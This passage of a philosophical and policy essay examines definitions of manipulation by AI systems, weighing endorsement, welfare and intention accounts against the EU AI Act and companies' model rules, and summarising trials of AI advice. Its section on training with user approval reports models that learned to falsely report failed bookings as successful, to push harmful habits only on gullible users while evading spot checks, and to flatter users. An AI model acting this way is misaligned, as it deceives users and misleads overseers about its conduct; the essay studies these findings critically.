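Sugden also thinks planners misread the preferences people do have, and in 2017 he questioned how many people really want nudges towards a healthy lifestyle. A diner who says "I shouldn't have had that cake" may mean she made a mistake, or she may just be admitting to a downside she was happy to accept. A planner who already favours fruit is likely to assume she made a mistake.

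Sunstein replied in 2018 by distinguishing several groups of people. Some have a clear preference beforehand, like a driver who has told a navigation app where she wants to go. Others have trouble with self-control. A third group would be content with the results of several different nudges, or has preferences that the nudge itself creates. Sunstein accepts that for this third group the standard doesn't settle which of several options planners should choose.

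That concession seems right. Sugden's objection is convincing about dessert but much weaker about a smoker who wants to quit and asks her friends to hide her cigarettes. The endorsement test has the same strengths and weaknesses, because it also requires the person to have formed a considered judgment before the influence begins.

### A donation and a diet

Two cases show where welfare accounts conflict with the endorsement test.

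A charity's chatbot persuades Rosa to give £10,000 of her £50,000 savings to malaria prevention. It tells her truthfully what the money is likely to achieve and reminds her that she will have to wait longer to buy a flat. She spends two more years in a noisy shared house. She would endorse the donation after any amount of reading and reflection.

Walter is 75 and loves pies. His supermarket wants its customers to eat better, and its staff have noticed that he never scrolls past the first page of the shopping app, so they move the pies to the fourth page. He starts buying vegetable soup and will probably live longer. If he had read everything about diet and thought about it for a month, he would have endorsed continuing to eat pies.

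| Account | Rosa's donation | Walter's diet |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsement test | Not manipulation, as she would endorse giving | Manipulation, as he would endorse the pies |
| Welfare, hedonist | Harmful if she loses more enjoyment than she gains from giving | Depends on how much he enjoys the extra years |
| Welfare, informed desire | Harmful if only desires about her own life count | Harmful |
| Welfare, objective list | Probably harmful, unless generosity is on the list | Beneficial if health outweighs what he loses |
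| Barnhill | Not manipulation, as she falls short of no ideal | Manipulation if overlooking the pies falls short of an ideal |
| Process endorsement | Not manipulation, as she would accept an honest explanation | Manipulation if he would object to the hiding |

On a hedonist account, whether Walter is better off with the pies or the soup depends on how much he enjoys the soup. Ten years with the pies at 8 points of enjoyment a year total 80 points. Twelve years with the soup total 72 points at 6 points a year, or 84 if he gets used to soup and enjoys those years at 7 points each.

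Rosa's case counts heavily against defining manipulation as harm. A charity that honestly explains what a donation would do has not manipulated its donors, even if they end up poorer. A welfarist might justify the appeal by pointing out that the children who avoid malaria gain far more than Rosa loses, but this still treats the appeal as a wrong that needs justifying.

Under the endorsement test, exaggerating how happy giving would make Rosa would also not count as manipulation by the chatbot, just as some benevolent lies about exercise do not. Under process endorsement, she has grounds for complaint if she would object to the exaggeration.

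In Walter's case, the main conflict is between the endorsement test and the objective list. Tarsney rejects objective standards and adds that paternalism is generally unnecessary where judgments about what is good aren't controversial. That seems hasty, since hardly anyone disputes that smoking is bad for people, and many smokers still can't stop. But most of those smokers would endorse stopping, so the endorsement test already allows an assistant to steer them. It protects people like Walter from such steering because they know the risks and care more about something else.

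### AI advice and well-being

The EU's AI Act bans manipulative techniques only where they cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to, so evidence about welfare matters for regulation as well as philosophy. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) reports a randomized trial run for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. Each person in a representative sample of 2,302 UK residents talked for 20 minutes with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the researchers set up in one of nine ways.

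In eight of the nine groups, people discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and in the ninth they talked about hobbies. Across the eight, the researchers varied the model's safety instructions, whether it gave specific or general advice, and whether it had the person's details. Participants completed questionnaires on mood and well-being before the conversation and straight after it, and about 95% returned to do so again two to three weeks later.

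At the follow-up, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the model's advice. So did 59.5% of the hobby group, who had also received some suggestions. Giving the model personal details raised the figure from 73.6% to 77.7%. People followed advice on serious matters too, including 62% of those with the most severe problems.

The advice brought no measurable benefit compared with talking about hobbies. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower on a combined measure of well-being (95% interval 0.03 to 0.15). By the follow-up, the difference had shrunk to 0.02, too small to distinguish from zero. Averages can hide harm to a minority, so the researchers also counted people whose depression or anxiety had become clearly worse. They made up about 6–8% of every group, including those who had talked about hobbies.

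People who followed the advice improved more than those who didn't, but this was just as true in the hobby group. People who are ready to change their lives may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better.

Every group in the trial talked to an AI, so the results can't show whether asking GPT-4o for advice is better than doing nothing. The trial also relied on participants to report whether they had followed the advice. And the researchers removed harmful messages before anyone saw them, though without this filter only about 1% of participants would have seen one.

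For a welfare account, this is fairly reassuring evidence about one short conversation. It is much less informative about manipulation on the other accounts. Suppose a participant took the model's advice to apply for a new job and felt the same three weeks later. The model might have persuaded her with good reasons or with flattery. People followed advice more often when the model flattered them more, but the researchers found this in an exploratory analysis and did not vary the flattery themselves.

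A fall in well-being wouldn't show manipulation either. Someone who honestly reviews a failing marriage with a chatbot may feel worse for good reason, and someone who gives up her evenings to care for her father may score lower on well-being and still endorse her choice. The trial didn't measure what participants would endorse under semi-ideal conditions.

Repeated use could have different effects. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked with a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Some chatbots were personalised with memory of earlier conversations or details from a survey, and others were not. How close people felt to the chatbot and how useful they found it depended more on repeated use than on personalisation. Seeking advice from the chatbot could also affect how willing people were to ask other people for advice.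 The study's main questions did not concern well-being, but one was whether people regretted what they had told the chatbot. Regret is closer to a test of endorsement than a mood score is, although the conversations may also have influenced it.

A 2025 trial by Kirk and colleagues, which Akbulut and colleagues summarise, is closer to CHATBOT. It varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its users and found some effects on their attachment to it. Giving the chatbot access to earlier conversations made people see it more as a friend than a tool, but did not affect their social and emotional health. Akbulut and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Ibrahim and colleagues in which repeated exposure to flattering AI advice made people less satisfied with their dealings with other people.

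People may like advice that has bad effects. Stanford University (2026) describes a study in *Science* in which chatbots often took the user's side in personal disputes, even when the user described harmful or illegal behaviour. This left users more convinced that they were right and less empathetic, yet they still preferred the agreeable chatbots. These users might well judge afterwards that they were better off. The harm may fall on someone else, such as a friend who never gets an apology, and an account based only on the welfare of the person influenced would leave it out.

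## Whether manipulation requires an intention

Chatbots that side with their users in personal disputes can leave those users too sure that they were right, and quite possibly nobody at the companies wanted this. If manipulation requires an intention, and software has no intentions, then software can't manipulate anyone. A company could then train an assistant to keep people talking, not care how the assistant did it, and truthfully say that nobody had manipulated its users.

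Still, not every influence that gets around a person's judgment is manipulation. Jessica Pepp and three other philosophers give an example in *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024). Daniel, three months sober, is at dinner when he sees a stranger who looks like the ex-partner he used to drink with. He suddenly wants to get drunk. The stranger has affected him without giving him any reasons, but hasn't manipulated him. Something has to distinguish manipulation from this kind of accident, and an intention is the obvious candidate.

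### From deliberate trickery to indifference

On the most demanding view, a manipulator must intend to lead someone astray. Noggle's 1996 account, for example, requires an attempt to move a person's beliefs, desires or emotions away from their ideal settings.

Marcia Baron argued in 2014 that this requirement is too strong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks it is enough to aim to get the other person to do what you want and be reckless about how you do it. On her view, a salesman who says whatever will close the deal can manipulate his customers even if he doesn't set out to mislead them and would happily tell them the truth if it sold as well. She adds that manipulators may be unaware of their aim.

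In an example Kate Manne gave the same year, a woman called Joan gives extravagant gifts to relatives who she thinks don't pay her enough attention. Joan seems to be trying to make them feel guilty, but she doesn't consciously intend to. Manne even thinks that people can behave manipulatively while consciously intending not to. Someone who thinks manipulation requires a conscious intention could deny that Joan manipulates her relatives, but might also have to deny that small children ever manipulate their parents, because small children may be unable to form the complicated intentions that some theories require.

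Joan has a motive, even if she hides it from herself, so her case doesn't obviously help with software. Klenk goes further and defines manipulation by something the influencer lacks. On his indifference view, influence is manipulative if it serves some goal and the aim of revealing reasons to the person doesn't explain the choice of method. Revealing reasons means helping someone act on good reasons because she recognises them, which a picture or a show of emotion can do as well as an argument. Klenk compares manipulation to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, which is talk by someone who doesn't care whether it is true.

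The indifference view covers both the teenager who nags and the surgeon who picks a wording for its effect. It also seems to cover the job candidate in a good suit, since she probably didn't choose the suit to inform the interviewer. Klenk can accept this because he thinks some manipulation, such as manipulation between lovers, is harmless. But then anyone who wants a rule against manipulation needs a further test to identify the harmful kind.

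### A politician with sound arguments

The ELECTION case shows how Klenk's view differs from accounts based only on effects. In it, a politician argues well for protecting the environment but doesn't care about the environment, and would switch to empty slogans if they won more votes. Klenk thinks she manipulates the voters, because she chose her arguments for their effectiveness.

A rival could believe every word of the same speech and deliver it just as well. Both audiences would hear the same reasons and reach the same conclusions, so the endorsement test has to classify the two speeches the same way. If the voters would endorse their votes under semi-ideal conditions, it implies that neither candidate manipulated them.

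That seems right about the voters, who have no cause to regret how they made up their minds. The candidates' attitudes matter more for what they will do next. If slogans start to work better, only one candidate will switch to them, so voters would be wise to check her next speech more carefully. We can call her a manipulative politician without saying that this speech manipulated anyone.

ELECTION is also a problem for an earlier version of Klenk's view. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk proposed that a manipulator fails at least one of two conditions. The first is that she would have chosen a different method if hers had not revealed reasons to the person. The second is that any method she chose would have revealed reasons. But suppose the voters are so sensible that only good arguments move them. The cynical politician would then drop any argument that didn't reveal reasons, because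 it would lose her votes, so she meets both conditions as reliably as her sincere rival does.

Klenk's later wording avoids this because it depends on what explains her choice. But explanations are harder to check than behaviour. An evaluator could see whether a speaker changes tactics with a more gullible audience, whereas with these voters there would be no change to see.

### Can machines manipulate?

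One option is to say that the assistant in CHATBOT doesn't manipulate its user, because nobody chose its methods. The user might still have a complaint about a harmful product, but it would differ from our complaint about a person who used the same methods.

Pepp and colleagues instead drop the requirement of an intention. They imagine an engineer at Instagram who builds an algorithm to recommend videos and advertisements that people will find interesting, measuring interest by viewing time and clicks. The algorithm learns to show Americans far-right videos calling for insurrection, followed by advertisements for guns. Some viewers sympathise, and others are horrified but can't look away. The engineer didn't expect this, so if there is a manipulator, it seems to be the algorithm.

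On their account, a feature or behaviour is manipulative if it meets two conditions:

- It tends to influence people in ways that bypass their rational decision-making.
- This tendency partly explains why the feature or behaviour is there.

The algorithm shows the videos partly because they hold the attention of people who wouldn't rationally choose to watch them. The effect of the stranger's face on Daniel doesn't explain why the stranger has that face, so the second condition rules this case out.

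The account may still cover too much. Suppose breeders favoured puppies with large, sad eyes because buyers couldn't resist them. The eyes then meet both conditions, but it would be odd to say that a puppy's eyes manipulate its owner. This problem matters less for a rule that applies only to AI systems.

A more cautious view is that machines manipulate only in a looser sense than people do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this view to a 2022 paper by Pepp and colleagues, and notes that Sven Nyholm writes of "manipulation-like" influence. In their 2024 summary, though, Pepp and colleagues deny that they are speaking metaphorically or imprecisely.

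Baron's view suggests that we could also trace the manipulation to the designer's lack of care, because the company in CHATBOT wanted the user to keep talking and may have been reckless about how the assistant kept the conversation going. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests looking for an intention in the designer, the product's purpose, the user, or the effects that someone could have foreseen. For example, it treats a promise that people can form "an actual emotional connection" with an AI companion as possible direct evidence of its designer's intention.

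This is a good way to decide whom to blame but a poor way to detect manipulation. *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* (2024), also by Klenk, describes software that tests versions of a website on visitors and automatically adopts the most effective one. A designer who only wanted a good website may end up with one that exploits its visitors. If she took every reasonable precaution, the manipulation can't be traced to a lack of care, but the website exploits its visitors just as much.

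The table shows what each account implies about the two cases.

| What the account looks for | ELECTION | CHATBOT |
|---|---|---|
| Intention to lead someone astray | No manipulation | No manipulation, as nobody chose the methods |
| Aim plus recklessness | Doubtful, as all her arguments are sound | Manipulation by the company, if it was reckless about the methods |
| Indifference to revealing reasons | Manipulation | Manipulation |
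| Bypassing of reason that explains the behaviour | No manipulation | Manipulation, if the methods bypass the user's reasoning |
| Movement away from the endorsed choice | No manipulation, if voters would endorse their votes | Undecided, if the user's judgment depends on how they reflect |

Klenk's account differs from that of Pepp and colleagues when the assistant holds the user's attention just by being good company. On Klenk's indifference view, this is still manipulation, because the assistant tells its jokes only to prolong the conversation. For Pepp and colleagues, it matters whether the jokes bypass the user's judgment, and a user who enjoys them and has the evening free may be choosing rationally to stay. Their answer seems better, since the indifference view would make almost any entertainment that software selects for its popularity manipulative.

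### Incentives and planning

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) look for features of a system that engineers might be able to measure. They discuss four that a definition of manipulation could use: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an incentive to do something if doing it would increase its reward in training. Researchers can look for incentives by drawing a diagram of what affects what. In CHATBOT, the assistant's messages may affect how lonely the user is, which affects how long the user talks, which determines the reward. Because that path runs through the user's loneliness, the assistant has an incentive to influence that loneliness. But it might never learn to do so, for instance because it had too little training. An incentive isn't strictly necessary for manipulation, since an untrained model could produce a manipulative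 message by a freak accident.

Carroll and colleagues therefore also consider intent, which they define without assuming that the system has a mind like ours. A system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. One way to test for intent is to change the consequences of the behaviour and see whether the behaviour changes. Suppose an assistant flatters its users, and researchers test it on simulated users who leave when it flatters them. If it switches to another way of keeping them, it was probably flattering people to keep them.

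If the assistant carries on flattering, the result is harder to interpret. Training may have given it a fixed habit of flattery because flattery kept people talking. Such an assistant wouldn't be planning anything, but it would still meet the second condition of Pepp and colleagues. Researchers could check this by retraining it with the new users and seeing whether the habit disappears.

Researchers haven't agreed on how to measure intent, which makes a definition of manipulation that requires it hard to apply. But a definition without intent could be too broad. A system that tries out random actions in training might send a single covert and harmful message by accident, and it seems wrong to call that manipulation.

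Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change her. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires covertness. In their view, a person who knows about the influence is being persuaded if she accepts it and coerced if she doesn't. That would make the teenager in NAGGING a coercer, which seems too strong. Measuring harm raises the familiar problem of choosing a baseline.

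Carroll and colleagues don't settle on a definition. They also stress that describing a system's intent doesn't relieve its designers of responsibility.

### Training on users' approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed how an incentive can produce manipulation that nobody asked for. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely, and repeatedly retrained it to earn better ratings from other language models playing the users. They used about 128,000 opening prompts, covering therapy-like chats, travel and other bookings, advice on risky actions, and political questions.

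Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In the booking setting, the tool failed, and users who couldn't see the failure tended to give bad ratings when the model reported it. The model learned to say the booking had succeeded, or to talk people out of the trip. When users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, it learned to leave out the drawbacks.

In one version of the therapy setting, only 2% of users were gullible and would reward the model for encouraging a harmful habit. The model learned to encourage the habit in those users while giving everyone else sensible advice. Spot checks would have difficulty catching this, because a random sample of 100 conversations would include two gullible users on average and would have a 13% chance of including none. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language also showed no difference between this model and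 the original.

The remedies Williams and colleagues tried were only partly effective. Adding safety examples improved the model's scores on standard tests but barely reduced the harm, even when the examples made up 75% of the training data. Using another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, however, the model stopped lying about bookings and learned to steer people away from making them.

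When Williams and colleagues let a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and it sometimes wrote that it would deceive the user for the user's own benefit. That looks like an intention to manipulate, but they draw no firm conclusion because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it arrives at its reply. Pepp and colleagues' account doesn't depend on whether the model has such an intention, since the effect of these tactics on users' ratings explains why the model learned them.

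The main limitation is that the users were simulated, and the researchers designed many of them to reward bad behaviour. The experiment shows what training on such ratings can do, but not how often real ratings would have this effect. But there is some evidence from real people. Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues in which models learned to mislead human evaluators about factual and coding questions. *Position* (2026), which argues for optimising language models for users' well-being, notes that OpenAI has withdrawn updates that made its models too flattering. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) cites reports that attribute such problems to giving too much weight to short-term preferences in training.

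The model in the 2024 experiment could single out gullible users from their messages. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a model can't easily tell what its users want. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, another small model, on the emotional reactions of simulated users, some of whom privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. The share who wanted this ranged from none to half. The researchers then gave the model 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Other Reddit users had judged half of the posters to be at fault.

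Before this training, the model cleared 34% of the at-fault posters of blame. That figure rose by three to four percentage points for every ten points added to the share of validation-seekers in training, and stayed about the same when training included none. In the models trained with the larger shares of validation-seekers, the rise was 11 points for at-fault posters who asked the model to tell them if they were wrong, only slightly less than the 13 points for those who made no request.

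When Zhang and colleagues gave the model each user's goal during training, it went back to targeting, clearing at least 96% of the posters who said they wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault. The study is limited by its use of simulated users in training and its reliance on Reddit's verdicts about who was at fault. But it suggests that checking for special treatment of vulnerable people isn't enough. That check could expose the model in the 2024 experiment but would miss one that had become too lenient with everyone.

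### What the endorsement test gains and loses

These experiments support Tarsney's decision to base his test on effects. An evaluator could apply the test without first deciding whether the model has intentions, by comparing what the model leads at-fault posters to believe and do with what they would endorse on informed reflection.

The drawback is that the test also covers honest mistakes, such as the insurance chatbot's use of the outdated price list. Updating the list will correct that mistake, but a tactic that a model has learned because it works may come back in another form, as it did when the booking model stopped lying and started discouraging people from travelling.

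We could add a condition like the one Pepp and colleagues use. Influence would then be manipulative if it both leads a person away from the choice she would endorse and is used partly because of its power to sway people. The chatbot with the old price list would no longer count as manipulative, because it recommends the policy that looks best on the information it has. But if the company noticed that the old prices sell more policies and left them in place for that reason, the chatbot would count as manipulative again.

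To apply this condition, an evaluator has to know how the company trained the system and why the company kept it as it is. Outsiders rarely have that information. Without the company's records, they could show that a chatbot misleads people, but often couldn't tell whether it does so by design or by mistake. A regulator could cover both possibilities, as the EU's AI Act does by referring to a technique's "objective" or "effect".

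## Definitions in law and in AI companies' rules

The words "objective" and "effect" come from Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, which bans some kinds of manipulation by AI systems. Philosophers usually treat accounts of manipulation based on the means of influence, on autonomy and on welfare as rivals. Under the Act, a system breaks the ban only if it meets conditions based on all three.

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and a company that breaks it risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In July 2026 the EU added two practices involving AI-generated sexual material to the Act's list of eight banned practices, but it did not change the ban on manipulation.

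### The conditions of Article 5(1)(a)

The ban applies only if the system uses subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The Act doesn't define "manipulative", so the wording alone doesn't help much with a disputed case. Recital 29, one of the explanatory passages at the front of the Act, covers both techniques that people aren't consciously aware of and techniques that they notice but can't control or resist. A subscription app therefore can't escape the ban just by telling users that it will send repeated reminders, though it could still argue that anyone can resist them.

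The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) give clearer examples. One is a chatbot that imitates the voice of a friend or relative to defraud someone. Another is a system that plays sounds or shows images to make its users anxious.

The technique must also have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting someone's behaviour. The word "effect" suggests that the distortion need not be intended, which seems to conflict with "purposefully". The European Commission's guidelines mostly treat the effect as enough. They cover systems that pick up manipulative techniques from their training data, or that learn to use them because human raters reward the results, much as the models of Williams and colleagues learned to mislead simulated users. The guidelines also describe a well-being chatbot built to promote healthy living that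 pushes some users into extreme exercise without rest or water. The ban can still apply even though the provider didn't intend this.

The distortion must come about by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision". This is closest to an autonomy account, but it covers only a person's competence to decide, not whether her motives are her own. The drafters took the wording almost unchanged from a 2005 EU directive that protects shoppers from unfair commercial practices, and it fits hidden fees better than pressure. In NAGGING, the parent has all the information but is worn out, so a court would have to decide whether tiredness impairs the ability to make an informed decision or only the will to stick to it.

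The person must then take a decision she "would not have otherwise taken", and this must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The harm condition resembles a welfare account, except that harm to someone else also counts. According to the recital, significant harm includes serious effects on physical health, mental health or finances, whether or not the provider intended them.

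The harm condition narrows the ban considerably. The European Commission describes, for example, a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. Quitting may be stressful and uncomfortable, but the chatbot isn't likely to do significant harm, so the ban doesn't cover it. If manipulation is defined as hidden influence, however, the chatbot does manipulate its users.

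The recital also protects lawful medical treatment and says that common and legitimate commercial practices, such as advertising that complies with the law, aren't in themselves harmful manipulation. That leaves a lot to judgment. The guidelines are not binding, and Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, stresses in *Prohibited practices* that each case needs its own assessment.

Other EU laws may still protect people whom an AI system manipulates without causing serious harm. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that EU data protection law and the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, already regulate many manipulative practices.

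### What the person would otherwise have decided

Under the Act, it is enough that the person would have decided differently without the technique. Under Tarsney's test, the technique must also lead her away from what she would endorse under semi-ideal conditions.

"Otherwise" could mean without the technique or without the AI system at all. Suppose 1,000 people are choosing home insurance, and 500 of them would buy flood cover if they never spoke to the insurer's chatbot. If the chatbot only gave them honest information about prices, 300 would buy it. The actual chatbot gives the same information but also falsely warns that the cheap policy is about to sell out, and only 200 buy flood cover. That is 300 fewer than with no chatbot and 100 fewer than with an honest one. The smaller figure seems right, because the Act's ban concerns decisions that result from the technique, and honest information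 about prices isn't a manipulative technique.

Each test can cover cases that the other doesn't. Tarsney's test counts hiding the pies from Walter as manipulation, but the Act would allow it even if an AI system had rearranged the shopping app, because eating soup does him no significant harm.

Suppose a climber has been putting off a dangerous ascent that he would endorse attempting however long he reflected on it. A travel company's chatbot tells him falsely that this is the last year for permits. He books the trip, falls and breaks his back. The ban could well apply, since the chatbot deceived him into a decision he wouldn't otherwise have made and serious injury was reasonably likely. By Tarsney's definition, the chatbot deceived the climber about the permits but didn't manipulate him, because he would have endorsed the decision to climb.

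The Act's comparison is easier to measure. Companies routinely show different versions of a product to randomly chosen users, so an investigator could compare the decisions of people who saw the false warning with those of people who didn't. The investigator wouldn't need to find out what users would endorse after reading the public record. But the comparison can show only that the technique changed people's decisions, not that the change was bad, so the Act relies on the harm condition for that.

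### LEAVING and CHATBOT under the Act

The Act regulates AI systems, so it doesn't apply to Irving. Suppose instead that a support app makes Tonya feel guilty about letting her friends down until she gives up the idea of going back to her partner.

| Condition | Closest account | LEAVING, with an app in place of Irving | CHATBOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique | Means of influence | Probably met, if the app exaggerates her guilt | Met if methods learned in training count |
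| Objective or effect of distorting behaviour | Intention or effect | Probably met | Probably met by effect |
| Appreciably impaired ability to make an informed decision | Autonomy | Doubtful, as she knows the facts | Depends on the methods |
| A decision the person would not otherwise have taken | Counterfactual without better conditions | Met, as she would have gone back | Probably met, if the user would have logged off |
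| Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely | Welfare | Not met | Doubtful for most users |

The app passes because staying away from an abusive partner is good for Tonya. If the partner had set up the app to make her feel guilty about leaving, the same tactic could be illegal, because going back would probably harm her. Focusing on harm is a sensible way for a regulator to set priorities, but it means the Act doesn't protect Tonya from an app that manages her feelings for her own good. On most accounts of autonomy, she has some reason to object to being managed this way.

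CHATBOT is a harder case because the harm may build up slowly. The UK trial of advice from GPT-4o can't show whether it does, since it tested only one short conversation per person. The recital mentions harms that accumulate over time, and the Commission recognises in its guidelines that a companion app can harm people by making them emotionally dependent on it. A regulator would therefore need to follow the assistant's users for months.

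Even then, a small harm to many people might escape the ban. If the assistant keeps a million users awake an extra 20 minutes a night, perhaps none of them suffers significant harm. The Act also mentions harm to a group of persons, but it gives no rule for adding up small losses.

### Sunstein's right not to be manipulated

A legislature could ban specific practices instead of setting a general standard. In *The Right Not To Be Manipulated*, Sunstein (2025) argues that it is time to recognise a moral right against manipulation, but that lawmakers should begin with only the most egregious forms of manipulation.

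Sunstein (2022), in *Manipulation As Theft*, argues that Kantians and welfarists should both accept a moral right not to be manipulated, for different reasons. A legal right is more difficult because a court needs to know what it covers. *You're Being Manipulated*, Next Big Idea Club's summary of Sunstein's 2025 book, gives his working definition of manipulation as trickery that doesn't respect a person's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. If a statute simply banned such trickery, sellers wouldn't know which sales pitches were legal, and the ban might cover flirting and office politics. Sunstein calls these problems vagueness and overbreadth.

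They matter less if the definition only helps lawmakers choose what to ban. For example, if some companies let people subscribe with one click but make them call to cancel, a legislature could require cancelling to be as easy as subscribing. A judge could apply that rule by comparing the two procedures, without deciding what manipulation is. An approximate definition is enough because the legislature can start with practices that fall under any reasonable version of it.

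Sunstein mainly compares manipulation to theft. The law forbids people to take someone's money by force or by lying, and he thinks it should also forbid them to take it by manipulation. Suppose 5,000 people each keep paying £10 a month for an app they don't want because cancelling is so confusing. The company takes £50,000 a month from them, possibly without lying, so fraud law might not cover it.

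The comparison with theft is persuasive about money and time but less so about beliefs and votes. In SELECTION, Anna may lead Bob to a view he would have rejected if he had heard everything, but she hasn't taken anything that could be stolen from him. The emphasis on trickery also leaves out pressure, such as the teenager's in NAGGING.

A list of banned practices can also fall behind the technology. For example, a law against false booking confirmations would have had no effect on Williams and colleagues' booking model after it switched tactics. The AI Act's general wording can cover tactics that nobody has thought of yet, but it leaves companies less certain about what is legal. Lawmakers can combine the two approaches, as the 2005 directive does with a list of practices that are always unfair and a general ban.

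### Rules that companies write for their models

A company can hold its models to a stricter standard than the law does, because it doesn't have to prove a violation in court. Anthropic trains its Claude models on *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith, January 2026), which describes the character and values the company wants them to have. It defines manipulation as trying to influence people "through illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency". It allows Claude to give evidence and arguments, and to appeal to emotions where this is accurate and relevant, but forbids techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or biases.

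This definition is mainly about the means of influence and doesn't require harm. Claude shouldn't flatter a patient into taking his heart medicine, even if the medicine would save his life. But the word "illegitimate" makes the definition depend partly on a moral judgment, so it can't settle a dispute about whether a particular framing is legitimate. Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that the line is complicated and want Claude to use its understanding of human ethics to draw it.

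Anthropic's rules for Claude also include a disclosure test. It is "a red flag for manipulation" if Claude wouldn't be comfortable telling someone how it is influencing her, or expects that she would be upset to find out. The second condition is close to process endorsement, although Claude has to predict the person's reaction. The rules' definition of deception is closer still, because it covers only false beliefs that the person hasn't consented to and wouldn't consent to if she understood what was happening. For example, it wouldn't cover a doctor giving a placebo to a patient who had asked to be given one someday, because she has already consented.

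The red flag works badly in CHATBOT. A model can be uncomfortable about a tactic only if it recognises the tactic, and the lonely user's assistant may have learned its methods without being able to describe them. The models that Williams and colleagues trained usually justified harmful advice as good for the user, so the red flag might not have appeared in many of them.

Another of Anthropic's rules covers part of this gap. Claude shouldn't encourage people to rely on it unless they would "endorse on reflection" that reliance. This is Anthropic's closest rule to Tarsney's test, but it concerns an ongoing habit instead of a single choice. Someone who just wants working code may be happy for Claude to always write it, but someone who wants to learn programming would object. Anthropic also wants people to feel better off after talking to Claude, which resembles Thaler and Sunstein's "as judged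 by themselves" standard. The other rules need to limit this aim, because flattery can also make people feel better off.

Anthropic's honesty rules apply only to what Claude sincerely asserts. If a campaign asks Claude to write a one-sided leaflet, the rules on avoiding harm determine whether Claude should help. Tarsney would apply the same test to the leaflet as to Claude's own advice, because either can mislead a voter.

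OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) promised not to let anyone use its models for "targeted or scaled" manipulation or for "undermining human autonomy". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared that version with the one of 29 October 2026 and found these commitments unchanged. The commitments don't define manipulation, and they concern what people do with the models more than how a model treats its user.

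OpenAI also said in February 2025 that its models shouldn't steer people in pursuit of an agenda. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company promised not to use system messages (instructions that users typically don't see) to make its models less objective. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists human agency among the five values behind the new version. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains this as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

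The new version also limits what a model may do with a prediction about the user's considered judgment. In the passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that he might regret it and help him think, but it shouldn't treat its prediction as "a decision the user has already made". OpenAI's warning is very close to Berlin's objection to people who claim to speak for someone's real self. Under this rule, the model can use the endorsement it predicts to guide its advice, but it can't act on that endorsement unless the user gives it.

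The rule helps less when the choice of what to point out determines the result. In the version of SURGERY where the patient's judgment depends on which report she reads first, a model could respect her decision completely and still determine it by mentioning the risks before the benefits. Mowshowitz complains more broadly that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases.

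Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework describes dangerous abilities that a model might develop and the precautions the company should take when a model gets close to them. The September 2025 version added harmful manipulation to these abilities. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations, and this misuse could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm on a large scale.

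This is a test of ability and harm. It doesn't depend on whether the model discloses its methods or whether people would endorse the results, and it depends little on the means used. A model that was extremely good at changing minds with sound arguments might have much of this ability without ever having manipulated anyone. That makes sense for a precaution, because the same ability could be dangerous if someone gave the model a worse aim.

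The framework handles small-scale cases badly. If an abusive partner used a chatbot to talk Tonya into coming back, the harm to her could be terrible but would be far below the framework's threshold. Google DeepMind would need another rule to stop its models from helping him.

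## Experiments that test AI influence against these definitions

Testing whether a model is near a threshold like Google DeepMind's requires measuring how it affects people's beliefs and behaviour, which researchers have now done with tens of thousands of volunteers. They can measure how much a chatbot changes people's beliefs and behaviour fairly easily, but it is much harder to tell whether people would endorse the changes.

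### Chatbots and deliberative polls

Deliberative polls are probably the closest anyone has come to putting large numbers of people in Tarsney's semi-ideal conditions. Citizens study briefing materials, discuss proposals and question experts. Organisers survey them before and after the deliberation to measure how far opinion has moved. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method at Stanford in the 1980s.

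Hewitt and colleagues used the results of four such polls, which took place in the United States between 2019 and 2023 with 393 to 962 participants each. The polls covered 65 proposals about taxes and benefits, voting, climate policy and the behaviour of chatbots. One proposal was that the government should give every adult $1,000 a month.

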